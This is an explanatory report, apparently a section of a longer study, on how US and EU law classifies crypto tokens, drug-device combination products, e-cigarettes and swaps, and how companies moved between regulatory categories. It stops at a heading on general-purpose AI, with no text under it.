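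No appeals court settled the matter. Terraform lost a fraud trial in 2024 and agreed to pay about $4.5 billion, though it didn't have most of the money. Ripple paid a $125 million penalty, and both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025. A third Manhattan judge, Katherine Polk Failla, had followed Rakoff in the SEC's case against the exchange Coinbase, but the agency dropped the case in February 2025.

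### Regulation by enforcement

In 2017 the SEC found that tokens issued by an investment club called The DAO were securities. From then until 2025, it told the industry what the law was mostly by suing companies. Critics, including two of its own commissioners, objected to this "regulation by enforcement". Companies also complained that registration was impractical. The forms assumed a company with shareholders and a board. A registered token could trade only on a registered securities exchange, and ordinary crypto users had no such exchange to use. Coinbase formally asked for tailored rules in 2022, and the SEC refused in a short letter the following year. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal and sent the matter back to the agency.

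The SEC answered that the law had been clear since 1946 and the companies disliked it. Gary Gensler, its chair from 2021 to 2025, maintained that most tokens were securities. The test's vagueness is also useful, because, as the Supreme Court has said, Howey's flexibility stops promoters from escaping "by creating new instruments" that a more precise definition would miss. Aereo tried a similar escape under copyright law. But flexibility is less useful when judges applying the same test to similar facts disagree, and the issuer learns whether its token is a security only after selling it.

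The larger gap was in the supervision of tokens that are not securities. These are usually commodities, which fall to the CFTC. The CFTC writes detailed rules for derivatives such as futures, but its powers are weaker in the "spot" market, where people buy the commodity itself. There it can sue over fraud and manipulation but cannot license exchanges or tell them how to look after customers' money. A crypto company that proved its tokens were not securities therefore left the SEC's supervision and faced almost no other. The two agencies had argued over their boundary before, in the case of swaps.

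The SEC and the CFTC sometimes claimed jurisdiction over the same token. In February 2023, news came out that SEC staff were preparing a case against the issuer of Binance USD, a dollar stablecoin, on the ground that the coin was an unregistered security. The next month the CFTC sued the exchange Binance and listed the stablecoin as a commodity in its complaint. The SEC later closed its inquiry without bringing a case.

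Investors lost large sums in these years, though not all because of classification. By the SEC's account, the collapse of TerraUSD and Luna in May 2022 wiped out about $40 billion of market value, which is more than people had paid in because it includes paper gains. When the exchange FTX failed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. FTX also owned LedgerX, a small derivatives exchange that the CFTC fully supervised. LedgerX had kept its customers' money separate and stayed solvent. This is a single case, but it is close to a direct comparison of supervised and unsupervised exchanges under one owner. Americans reported $9.3 billion in crypto-related losses to the FBI in 2024, but most of that was fraud, which is illegal however the law classifies a token, so the figure does not measure losses from the regulatory gap.

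The SEC's crypto policy changed with the president. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) contrasts the agency's aggressive approach under Joe Biden with its approach under Paul Atkins, a former crypto industry adviser whom Donald Trump chose to lead it.

### Five classes of token

In March 2026 the SEC published an interpretation of how the Howey test applies to crypto, which sorts tokens into five classes. The CFTC agreed to follow it.

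| Class | What it is | Examples the agencies give | Security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | Gets its value from the use of a working network and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, XRP, Dogecoin | No |
| Digital collectible | Art, game items, internet memes | CryptoPunks, the meme coin WIF | No |
| Digital tool | A ticket, membership or credential | Ethereum Name Service domain names | No |
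| Stablecoin | Designed to keep a stable value | Dollar-backed coins | Depends on the type |
| Digital security | A share, bond or other security recorded on a blockchain | Tokenised shares | Yes |

A token from any of the first three classes can still be sold as part of an investment contract, as the Howey company's land was, so the classes matter less than they seem to. The law firm Chapman and Cutler calls the transaction "the proper unit of analysis". The agencies then explain when the investment contract begins and ends.

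An investment contract begins when the issuer induces people to buy by promising essential managerial work from which they could reasonably expect a profit. The promise has to come from the issuer or with its authority, before or during the sale, through a channel such as its website, a private message or a technical "whitepaper". A promise probably creates an investment contract if it sets out a plan with milestones, named staff and funding, but probably doesn't if it is only a vague boast.

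A token's link to an investment contract ends when buyers can no longer reasonably connect the issuer's promise with the token. This may happen because the issuer has done what it promised or because it has plainly given up. Whether it has done what it promised depends on how it described the job, so if it promised a "decentralised" network, its own definition of that word applies. Once the link ends, securities law no longer applies to trades in the token, but the issuer remains liable for an illegal sale or for lies it told earlier.

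On resales, the agencies' position is somewhere between those of the two Manhattan judges. Unlike Torres, the agencies do not treat the anonymity of the exchange as decisive. If buyers on an exchange would still reasonably expect the issuer to deliver on its promises, their purchases are securities transactions. But the agencies also say that a token can separate from the investment contract as soon as the issuer hands it over, which makes the securities category much easier to leave than Rakoff's reasoning suggests. For example, the agencies now list LBRY Credits as a digital commodity, although a court found in 2022 that LBRY, a video-sharing company that later closed, had sold them as unregistered securities. The two positions are compatible because the court was judging the company's sales and the agencies are classifying the token today.

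The law firm Croke Fairchild warns in *SEC/CFTC Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) that the approach creates a "perverse incentive" to disclose less before a sale, because classification depends almost entirely on the issuer's statements. The agencies encourage issuers to publish clear plans with timelines, but an issuer that does so is more likely to face securities-law duties than one that posts slogans. This is a serious fault because securities law exists to get information to buyers.

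Meme coins are the hardest case for the scheme. Under the interpretation they are collectibles, because their price depends on fashion. Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto payments, found in May 2025 that about 764,000 digital wallets had lost money on the coin that Trump launched that January, while 58 had each made more than $10 million. One person can own several wallets, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people bought the coin for entertainment. The classification may still be correct under Howey, because a promoter who promises no work gives buyers no managerial efforts to rely on, and would have little to disclose in a prospectus.

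Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that the interpretation does not necessarily bind courts and does not settle how state securities laws apply. A later SEC can also replace it, as successive administrations have replaced the Labor Department's contractor rule.

### A form for leaving the category

The SEC complains in a fact sheet that issuers used to have to comply "forever", whatever happened to their promises. In August 2026 it proposed "Regulation Crypto Assets" to put the way out of these obligations into binding rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026) goes through the 401-page text. The rules would work as follows for a start-up that wants to raise $4 million to build a file-storage network.

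1. The start-up files a notice and publishes information about its team, code, plans, conflicts of interest and the allocation of tokens. It can then raise up to $5 million over as long as four years without full registration.
2. It updates the information while it builds.
3. Within four years of the notice it files a transition report, Form TR. On this form it states whether it has completed, or permanently stopped, the work it promised, and whether it plans to promise anything new.
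4. If it has finished or stopped for good and makes no new promises, the law treats the investment contract as having ended. Securities rules then no longer apply to sales of the token.
5. If the work is still going on, the start-up must describe where it stands and what it intends to do.

Bigger projects run from the United States could raise up to $75 million a year, with more disclosure and financial statements. States could no longer require registration of these offerings but could still pursue fraud.

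The issuer certifies the change itself. The SEC can challenge the certification, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026). This arrangement is reasonable because the issuer knows best what it has built, and an agency with thousands of tokens to review would be slow. But the issuer also wrote the promise it is certifying as kept, so it could promise little and meet that promise quickly. Stopping work also counts, so a team could abandon a project and lose its reporting duties when holders most want to know what happened. The SEC's view is that a token nobody manages has no managers to report on, and buyers can still sue over the team's earlier statements.

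Comments closed on 20 October 2026, and the rules are not final. On 24 November Senator Elizabeth Warren and two Democratic colleagues asked Atkins to withdraw the proposal (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). Warren and one of those colleagues also criticised a separate exemption for platforms that trade tokenised securities, arguing that it would treat crypto firms better than the traditional markets they compete with.

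### Stablecoins and the GENIUS Act

Congress created a dedicated legal category for stablecoins in the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. The act covers "payment stablecoins", tokens meant for payment whose issuer must redeem them for a fixed amount of money. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. Issuers need approval from a federal or state regulator and must hold a dollar of cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. They must publish the make-up of the reserve every month. If an issuer fails, holders have first claim on the reserve.

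A coin from an approved issuer is neither a security nor a commodity. Its category depends on the issuer's licence, which a regulator can grant or revoke, rather than on what buyers expect. The old tests still apply to a coin from an unapproved issuer. TerraUSD could not have qualified because it lacked the required reserve.

The Act forbids issuers to pay holders interest "solely" for holding, using or keeping the coin. Without this ban, a stablecoin would be close to a bank account without a bank's duties. However, the ban names issuers, and most people hold stablecoins through an exchange. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, invests its reserve and passes much of the interest to the exchange Coinbase under a revenue-sharing agreement. Coinbase has paid customers rewards on their USDC, at about 4 percent a year in 2025. At that rate, someone with $10,000 in USDC would get about $400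 a year, much as from a savings account, though the issuer has paid them no interest.

Banks call this a loophole and say it will draw away the deposits they lend out. Crypto firms reply that Congress limited the ban to issuers on purpose, that card companies pay rewards too, and that banks could compete by paying savers more. Both sides describe the law accurately. A Senate draft in January 2026 would have forbidden rewards paid only for holding a coin but allowed rewards for activity, such as making payments. Coinbase withdrew its support for the bill within days. Under the draft, companies would have had to work out how little activity would qualify for a reward. Crypto's relationship with banks was still the main point of contention on the eve of the Senate vote in September, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026).

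### Europe's three classes

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) has applied in full since 30 December 2024. Tokens that count as financial instruments, such as tokenised shares, stay under the older securities rules. MiCA classifies the rest by what their value is tied to.

| Class | Reference | Main duties of the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| E-money token | One official currency | Must be a bank or licensed e-money firm, and redeem at face value at any time |
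| Asset-referenced token | Anything else, such as gold or several currencies | Needs authorisation and must hold a reserve |
| Other crypto-assets | None, or access to a service | Must publish a white paper and send it to the national regulator, which does not approve it |

The EU avoided much of the American difficulty by requiring disclosure when nearly any token is sold, regardless of what the buyer expects to gain. MiCA puts tokens that fund an unbuilt network in the same class as tokens that pay for a finished one, so it needs no procedure for reclassifying a token once its network is built. An issuer of a token in the residual class must explain to the regulator why the token does not belong in another category. The issuer must update the white paper if the facts change, and the regulator can dispute the classification. Tokens must still be distinguished from financial instruments,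 which each country defined when it put the EU's securities directive into national law, so the same token could in principle be classified differently in France and Austria.

MiCA also avoided the gap over rewards. It forbids issuers, exchanges and other service providers from paying interest, and counts as interest any benefit that depends on how long a person holds the coin. But e-money tokens are also money under EU payments law, so a firm that transfers them for customers could need two licences for one service. In June 2025 the European Banking Authority advised national regulators not to enforce the second licence requirement until March 2026.

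The largest stablecoin, Tether's USDT, never obtained authorisation, and exchanges stopped offering it to European customers by the spring of 2025. Europeans can still hold USDT in a private wallet or trade it through software that no company operates.

### The CLARITY Act in the Senate

The GENIUS Act did not change the rules for exchanges or for any other kind of token. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, was meant to cover both. It would give the CFTC the power over spot markets that it has lacked, and require exchanges dealing in "digital commodities" to register with it and protect customers' money.

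In the version that the House of Representatives passed by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, leaving the SEC's supervision depended on the network, not on the issuer's promises. The issuer, or others connected with the project, could certify to the SEC that a blockchain was "mature", meaning that no person or group acting together controlled it. Holding 20 percent of the tokens or votes would count against this. The certification would take effect after 60 days unless the SEC objected. Compared with Form TR, this process would give the SEC a fixed period for review and a fact about ownership to check. But founders can arrange their holdings to stay below 20 percent, and separate wallets do not reveal who is acting together.

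The Senate Banking Committee approved its version of the bill by 15 votes to 9 in May 2026. On 15 September, a motion to begin considering the bill on the Senate floor failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, so senators did not vote on the bill's contents (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*, 2026).

Opponents told NPR that the bill would write lenient rules into law and give most of the oversight to the much smaller CFTC so that the industry could avoid scrutiny. Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, replied that tens of millions of Americans already held products without clear supervision. The critics are right that the CFTC would need far more staff. VanGrack's argument is stronger for the spot market, where no federal agency licenses exchanges, so even lenient rules would add supervision. But the bill might reduce supervision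 of tokens that the SEC could regulate today under Howey.

In November, Senator Cynthia Lummis, the CLARITY Act's leading advocate, was still arguing that the bill closed a token loophole Democrats had raised, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it lapses and its supporters must start again. The SEC could go ahead with its proposed Regulation Crypto Assets without the bill, but the proposal covers only token sales, not the registration of intermediaries, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026).

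| Text | What lets a token change category | Who certifies the change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 interpretation | The issuer keeps its promises or clearly gives up | Nobody formally: the issuer announces it, and the SEC or a court may disagree | In force, but does not bind courts |
| Regulation Crypto Assets | The same, with no new promises | The issuer, on Form TR, subject to challenge by the SEC | Proposed |
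| GENIUS Act | The issuer gains or loses its approval | A federal or state regulator | Takes effect by 18 January 2027 |
| CLARITY Act (House version) | Nobody controls the network any longer | The issuer or others connected with the project; the SEC has 60 days to object | Stalled in the Senate |
| MiCA | What the token refers to, or the rights it gives, changes | The issuer explains its classification, and a national regulator can reject it | In force |

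### Software without an operator

All of these laws depend on having somebody to license. In decentralised finance, or DeFi, people lend and trade through programs that run automatically on a blockchain, and there may be no company in the middle. MiCA excludes services that run in a "fully decentralised manner" without an intermediary, but does not define the phrase. The House version of the CLARITY Act exempted people who merely write or run such software, though not from the rules on fraud. Davis Wright Tremaine lists DeFi among the issues the SEC's proposal leaves open.

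Some programs called "decentralised" run without anyone who can alter them. In others, a few founders hold a master key or own enough voting tokens to win any ballot. The SEC and CFTC use a strict definition, under which nobody may have operational, economic or voting control, but a regulator has to find out who owns the wallets before applying it.

The company bZeroX tried to exploit this difficulty. It offered crypto trading with borrowed money, which in the United States requires registration with the CFTC. In 2021 its founders transferred control of the software to the holders of a voting token, who became known as the Ooki DAO. One founder had told users that the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply, because the community would be in charge. The CFTC sued the group itself in 2022 and delivered the court papers through the help box on its website. A federal judge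 accepted that the Ooki DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, and in 2023 fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website offline. The order could not remove the trading programs, which were on the blockchain. Nobody defended the case, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a contested one would end.

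## Earlier gaps in medicine, tobacco and finance

Most of the new rules on crypto are too recent to judge. Three older disputes have run long enough to show how quickly each gap was addressed, whether the solution lasted and what companies did next. One is over medical products that are part drug and part device, another is over e-cigarettes, and the third is over swaps, a kind of financial contract. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both the medical products and the e-cigarettes.

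### Medicines built into devices

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open. New tissue often grows around the stent and narrows the artery again, so manufacturers began coating stents with a drug that slows this growth. A coated stent is both a mechanical support and a medicine.

US law defines a drug as an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A device has the same purposes, but it must be an instrument, implant or similar article that does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolised. The FDA has separate centres for drugs, devices and biological products such as vaccines. Companies must prove in clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective. Devices fall into three classes by risk, and generally only the riskiest need similar proof for approval.

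A company cares a good deal about which FDA centre reviews its product. Lavender's *Regulating Innovative Medicine* lists some of the differences. In fiscal year 2005 the highest application fee was about $240,000 for a device and more than $670,000 for a drug. Companies can get special incentives for drugs against diseases that affect up to 200,000 Americans, but the limit for the nearest device equivalent is 4,000. In the 1990s the FDA sent most ultrasound contrast agents, which make scans clearer, to its drug centre but sent one company's to its device centre. Two of the companies at the drug centre estimated their extra costs at $1.5 million and $3.7 million. In 1997 a court told the FDA not to treat similar products differently without a good reason.

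Medical products that straddled legal categories never escaped review, as unlicensed taxis and unregistered tokens did, but the gap caused delay, expense and inconsistency. Until 1990 the FDA had no statutory rule for these products, and its centres relied on what the agency's *Intercenter Agreement Between the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* calls "ad hoc agreements".

In that year Congress told the agency to assign each combination product to a centre according to its "primary mode of action". Congress did not define the phrase, and the FDA did not define it until it published a rule in the Federal Register (2005). The Office of Combination Products, which Congress created in 2002, now applies the test as follows.

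1. The company files a "request for designation", in which it describes every way the product works and recommends a centre.
2. The office decides which single mode of action will contribute most to the product's intended therapeutic effect. The centre for that type of product takes the lead.
3. If the office can't tell with reasonable certainty, it looks for a centre that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness.
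4. If there is no such centre, it chooses the one with the most expertise in the product's most significant safety and effectiveness questions.

If the office does not decide within 60 days, the company's own recommendation takes effect. The FDA's 2004 proposal for the rule, *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product*, works through three examples.

| Product | What each part does | Where the procedure ends | Lead centre |
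|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stent | The tube holds the artery open; the drug limits regrowth | Step 2: the tube does the main work | Devices |
| Implanted disc that releases chemotherapy | The disc controls the release; the drug keeps the tumour from returning | Step 2: the drug does the main work | Drugs |
| Contact lens containing a glaucoma drug (hypothetical) | The lens corrects vision; the drug treats glaucoma | Step 4: neither effect is secondary, no similar product exists, and the drug raises the harder questions | Drugs |

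A second glaucoma lens would stop at step 3, because the drug centre would already be handling the first one.

The procedure decides only who leads the review. The lead centre can consult the others and may require separate applications for the drug and the device. Before the rule was final, Lavender objected that the main mode of action may lie in the "eye of the beholder", and that a company can influence the answer through its claims and product design. Lavender would have let the Office of Combination Products regulate these products itself. That would have ended the sorting between centres, but the office would have needed its own cardiologists and chemists, and companies would have argued about what counts as a combination. The FDA compared its definition with the vast majority of its past assignments and found that they would not have changed. This is good evidence that the rule was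 predictable, though it doesn't show that the past assignments were right.

Device makers have also complained that the FDA tends to classify products as drugs. Congress addressed this in 2016, but two years later the trade group AdvaMed was still asking the agency to clarify that "any chemical action" in the body does not by itself make a product mainly a drug, according to RAPS's *AdvaMed Raises Questions With FDA's Combo Product Proposed Rule* (2018). The procedure has kept working, and in November 2025 the director of the FDA's Office of Combination Products said the office had generally met its obligations despite losing staff, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *OCP director*.

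### One substance, two definitions

The procedure is for products with two components, so it did not cover a single substance that fitted both definitions. Genus Medical Technologies sells a barium drink called Vanilla SilQ, which coats the digestive tract so that it shows up on X-rays. Barium sulfate is inert, so the FDA accepted that the drink appeared to meet the definition of a device. But some other contrast agents work chemically, and the agency wanted to regulate all contrast agents as drugs. Genus estimated that clearance as a device would cost about $60,000. Approval as a drug would cost more than $500,000, plus $186,000 a year to stay on the market.

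The FDA argued that every device also meets the broader definition of a drug, so it could choose which rules to apply. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Congress had matched the device rules to the risk of each product, but the FDA's reading would have let it regulate any device, however harmless, as a drug. The judges were "especially troubled" that the FDA could not identify a limit to this power. They held that the narrower definition prevails, so the FDA must regulate devices as devices unless they are part of a combination product. The FDA may still decide, in close cases, whether a product meets the definition of a device.

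The FDA then prepared to move some approved drugs to device status and refund their fees, but it never had to finish. In December 2022, twenty months after the ruling, Congress declared that contrast agents, radioactive drugs and many standard non-prescription medicines are drugs, as the FDA explains on its page about the case. FDLI's *Regulating Contrast Agents as Drugs* (2023) describes the law as Congress's response to Genus. Although the company had won its case, its product ended up in the category it had sued to leave. The FDA must still decide case by case whether certain eye products are drugs or devices, according to Citeline's *Contrast Agents Regain ‘Drug’ Status*.

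### E-cigarettes before the tobacco rules

An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine into a vapour that the user inhales. Nicotine acts on the body, so the liquid could be classed as a drug and the heater as a medical device. But most people use e-cigarettes for the same reasons they smoke, and the nicotine usually comes from tobacco plants, so e-cigarettes could also be classed as tobacco products.

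The FDA tried to treat ordinary cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. The Supreme Court rejected this in 2000, partly because the agency would have had to ban cigarettes as unsafe, which Congress clearly had not intended. In 2009 Congress passed the Tobacco Act, which gave the FDA separate powers over any product "made or derived from tobacco" that is not a drug or a device.

Two months before the Tobacco Act became law, the FDA had stopped a shipment of e-cigarettes at the border as unapproved drug-device combinations. The importer, NJOY, had been selling them since 2007, marketing them for "smoking pleasure" and making no medical claims. In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could use drug law only against e-cigarettes sold for treatment, such as helping people stop smoking. The rest came under the Tobacco Act. The FDA objected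 that it would lose the means to push e-cigarettes towards healthier designs, but the court pointed out that the Act let it restrict sales and advertising and set product standards.

The FDA could not yet use these powers on e-cigarettes. The Act applied immediately only to cigarettes, loose tobacco for rolling and smokeless tobacco. To extend it to any other product, the FDA had to issue a rule, and the rule covering e-cigarettes took effect in August 2016, five years and eight months after the judgment. Until then, no federal law set a minimum age for buying e-cigarettes, although many states did. The ruling also gave companies a reason not to study whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit, because advertising such a result would have made the product legally a drug.

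The government's National Youth Tobacco Survey asks high-school students whether they have used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days.

| Year | Share who had | Federal rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | None specific to e-cigarettes |
| 2015 | 16.0% | None specific to e-cigarettes |
| 2017 | 11.7% | Tobacco law applies, but existing products need no authorisation yet |
| 2019 | 27.5% | The same |
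| 2020 | 19.6% | Minimum age of 21; FDA acts against most flavoured cartridges |
| 2022 | 14.1% | Law extended to synthetic nicotine in April |
| 2024 | 7.8% | The same |

The survey's methods changed during the pandemic, so comparisons across 2020 are rough. Teenage use rose about tenfold while the FDA had no rule, but it also more than doubled in the two years after 2017, when the FDA was already regulating e-cigarettes. Juul's small, high-nicotine device, on sale since 2015, accounts for much of that second rise. The 2016 rule's main requirement was that manufacturers apply for authorisation, but the FDA let existing products stay on sale and postponed the deadline to 2022, until a court brought it forward to 2020. The requirement was therefore suspended during the years when teenage use grew fastest.

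### Synthetic nicotine

In early 2020 the FDA moved against fruit-flavoured cartridges but left disposable e-cigarettes alone, and many young users switched to disposables. That July the agency told the maker of Puff Bar, a popular disposable, to take it off the market. The brand returned in early 2021 with nicotine that the company said was made in a laboratory. The molecule is the same, but the company reasoned that the FDA's tobacco powers did not apply because the nicotine was no longer "made or derived from tobacco". Later that year, young users named Puff Bar more often than any other brand in the national survey.

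The FDA might have argued that Puff Bar's product was an unapproved drug, since the 2010 ruling concerned only nicotine from tobacco, but it never tested that argument against the company in court. It also could not write another rule like the 2016 one, because it could extend the law only to products that met Congress's definition of a tobacco product.

In December 2021 Robert Califf, the nominee to lead the FDA, told a Senate hearing that he would work to close the synthetic nicotine loophole, and a bill followed the next day (CStore Decisions, *Synthetic Nicotine Products Now Regulated by FDA*, 2022). Congress put the text into a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022. The legal definition of a tobacco product now includes anything "containing nicotine from any source" that people are meant to consume (National Law Review, *FDA Receives Authorization to Regulate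 Synthetic Nicotine*, 2022). From 14 April the existing tobacco rules, including the ban on free samples, also applied to synthetic nicotine (FDA, 2023).

Manufacturers had until 14 May to apply for authorisation. More than 200 of them filed over a million applications, according to Vaping360's *FDA and Synthetic Nicotine*. From mid-July, they could not legally sell a product without authorisation.

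Congress changed the legal test from the ingredient's source to its chemical identity. Some companies have since responded by using 6-methylnicotine, a slightly altered molecule that has similar effects but is not chemically nicotine.

Unauthorised products have caused more trouble than new molecules. They plainly belong to the regulated category, but the FDA has struggled to process applications or remove unauthorised products from sale. By September 2026 its backlog was causing it to routinely miss the legal deadline for decisions, and it was promising simpler rules, according to Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026). In August an appeals court had overturned its refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured products, finding that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, *US court overturns FDA vape denials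 over unlawful rule*, 2026).

The FDA has also become more lenient by choice. In May 2026 it authorised four e-cigarettes made by Glas, including the first fruit-flavoured ones (FDA, 2026). According to an internal memo described in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026), smokers who tried Glas products in a three-month study were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes, but the mango and blueberry versions did no better than the tobacco-flavoured one. The FDA had previously expected a flavour to bring adults an extra benefit. It waived this for Glas because users have to unlock each device, which it thought would keep young people away. The same month it published guidelines that could let more unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches stay on sale, which surprised senior officials in its own tobacco centre, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided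 by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

### How a swap copies a share or a barrel of oil

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on a price, an interest rate or an event, without either having to buy the thing itself. For example, a fund that expects a $50 share to rise could borrow $500,000 at 5 percent and buy 10,000 shares. Or it could sign a "total return swap" with a bank. The bank pays the fund any rise in the price of 10,000 shares, and the fund pays the bank any fall, plus 5 percent a year on $500,000. The bank would also pass on any dividends, so the fund's result after a year is the same either way.

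| Share price after a year | Borrow and buy | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Shares worth $600,000, less $525,000 to repay: gain of $75,000 | Receives $100,000, pays $25,000: gain of $75,000 |
| $40 | Shares worth $400,000, less $525,000 to repay: loss of $125,000 | Pays $100,000 and $25,000: loss of $125,000 |

Other swaps work like futures, the standard contracts that people trade on exchanges to fix a price for a later date. An airline might agree to pay a bank $80 a barrel on 100,000 barrels of oil and receive the market price in return. If oil rises to $95, the airline gains $1.5 million, and if it falls to $70, the airline loses $1 million, just as if it had bought futures at $80.

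A credit default swap looks like insurance. The seller collects a regular fee and pays out if a borrower defaults. But the buyer does not have to own any of the borrower's debt, so the swap can simply be a bet that the borrower will default. Depending on its terms, a swap could resemble a security, a futures contract, an insurance policy or a wager, and each had a different regulator.

### From the 1982 accord to the 2000 exclusion

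The SEC and the CFTC were already arguing about other hybrids. Around 1980, exchanges wanted to trade futures and options on share indexes and on mortgage-backed securities, and a Chicago exchange went to court to stop the SEC from approving a rival's product. The two agencies' chairs, John Shad and Philip Johnson, agreed on a split that Congress made law in 1982 and early 1983. The SEC would regulate options on securities and share indexes, and the CFTC would regulate futures on broad share indexes. They could not agree on futures on single shares, so the deal banned them. The ban was supposed to be short but lasted until 2000.

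The accord sorted contracts by whether they were options or futures and did not mention swaps, which were only just appearing. IBM and the World Bank made the first well-known swap in 1981. The law required futures to trade on an exchange, so if a judge had ruled that a swap was a futures contract, a party losing money on the swap might have been able to refuse to pay. The CFTC reduced that risk in 1993 by formally exempting most swaps from this requirement.

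In 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, asked publicly whether swaps needed more regulation. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected, and Congress barred the CFTC from acting for six months. In December 2000, Congress excluded most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority. It also stopped the SEC from regulating them as securities, except to pursue fraud, and shielded them from state gambling laws. Earlier that year, New York's insurance regulator had said that a credit default swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss.

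Lawmakers therefore created this gap on purpose. Supporters argued that banks and big companies could look after themselves, that unclear law made contracts riskier, and that the business would otherwise move to London. The argument about legal certainty was good, but it concerned the two parties to a contract and barely covered the harm to others if one of them could not pay.

Derivatives traded outside exchanges, most of them swaps, had a total face value of about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 and more than $670 trillion by mid-2008, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Face value is the sum used to calculate payments, like the $500,000 in the example, so it greatly overstates what people could lose.

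### AIG's losses and the 2010 division

A subsidiary of the insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on about $80 billion of securities, many of them backed by risky mortgages. It did not have to hold reserves against the swaps, as an insurance company would, or put up money at the start, as a futures trader would. As the securities lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, its customers became entitled to demand billions of dollars in collateral, which AIG could not pay. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion, and the government's commitments eventually reached about $182 billion.

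AIG lost $99 billion that year, and these swaps accounted for less than a third of it. Its life insurers had also lent out their securities and put the cash into mortgage investments. A federal banking regulator oversaw the group because it owned a savings bank. The 2000 law was thus only one cause of the collapse. But with ordinary collateral rules, AIG would have had to put up cash as it sold the swaps, and would probably have sold fewer.

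The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 ended the exclusion and divided swaps between the two agencies according to what the payments depend on. The SEC regulates "security-based swaps", which depend on a single security or loan, or on an index of nine or fewer securities. The CFTC regulates swaps based on interest rates, commodities and broader indexes. The fund's share swap falls under the SEC and the airline's oil swap under the CFTC. A credit default swap on one company falls under the SEC, but one on a standard index of 125 companies falls under the CFTC. Both agencies regulate a few mixed swaps. Dealers must register, report their trades and exchange collateral, and many standard swaps must go through a clearing house, which guarantees payment to both sides and collects collateral from each.

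In October 2012, as new rules for swaps were taking effect, the exchange operator ICE converted its energy swaps into futures so that its customers would avoid the duties of swap dealers. This did little harm to the public, because the CFTC also supervises futures.

The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 was much more expensive. Archegos had used total return swaps like the one above to bet on the shares of a handful of companies through several banks. It owned few of the shares itself, so it did not have to disclose its stakes, and each bank knew only about its own contracts. When the share prices fell, the banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. Archegos's contracts were security-based swaps, and the SEC's main rules for them did not take effect until later that year.

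Some companies now want their products to count as swaps. Dodd-Frank defines a swap broadly enough to cover some contracts that pay out on an event with economic consequences. Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the CFTC, offers contracts on the results of sports matches. It argues that these are swaps, so the CFTC should regulate them and state gambling laws should not apply. In early rulings in 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey sided with Kalshi and one in Maryland ruled against it.

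### Speed and durability

| Legal device | How long it took | How well it has lasted | What got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaking procedure for combination products | 60 days for each product, but the FDA took 15 years to define the test | The same basic test since 1990 | Single substances that fitted both definitions |
| FDA's power to extend tobacco law | Almost six years from the 2010 ruling to the rule | Still in force | Synthetic nicotine, within five years |
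| Congress's change to the definition of a tobacco product | About a year after Puff Bar returned | Still in force | Altered molecules; unauthorised products |
| Split of swaps between the SEC and CFTC | Under two years from AIG's rescue to the Act, then up to 11 years for the rules | The dividing line has not moved | Archegos; swaps turned into futures |

Congress acted faster on nicotine than the FDA did, although the agency already had the power to extend the law. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FDA, because its 2016 rule brought in a whole industry, along with cigars and pipe tobacco, and had to explain what each manufacturer must do. The 2022 amendment added a few words to an existing system, in a spending bill that had to pass. The AIG case also shows how much a crisis can speed up legislation. After the law passed, the CFTC began to require clearing in 2013, but dealers in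 security-based swaps did not have to register with the SEC until late 2021.

Dividing jurisdiction by subject gives clear answers as long as new products resemble those already listed. The nine-security threshold is easy to apply to a share index, but it did not help regulators decide whether a crypto token was a security or a commodity, and the SEC and CFTC were soon arguing again.

The tie-breaking procedure has held up best because its last step always produces an answer. But it works only where every possible answer leads to some form of review, so a company can gain little more than a cheaper or more familiar centre. Puff Bar's maker argued that no part of the FDA had authority over its product, and a rule for choosing between centres cannot settle that.

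## General-purpose AI under laws that depend on intended purpose

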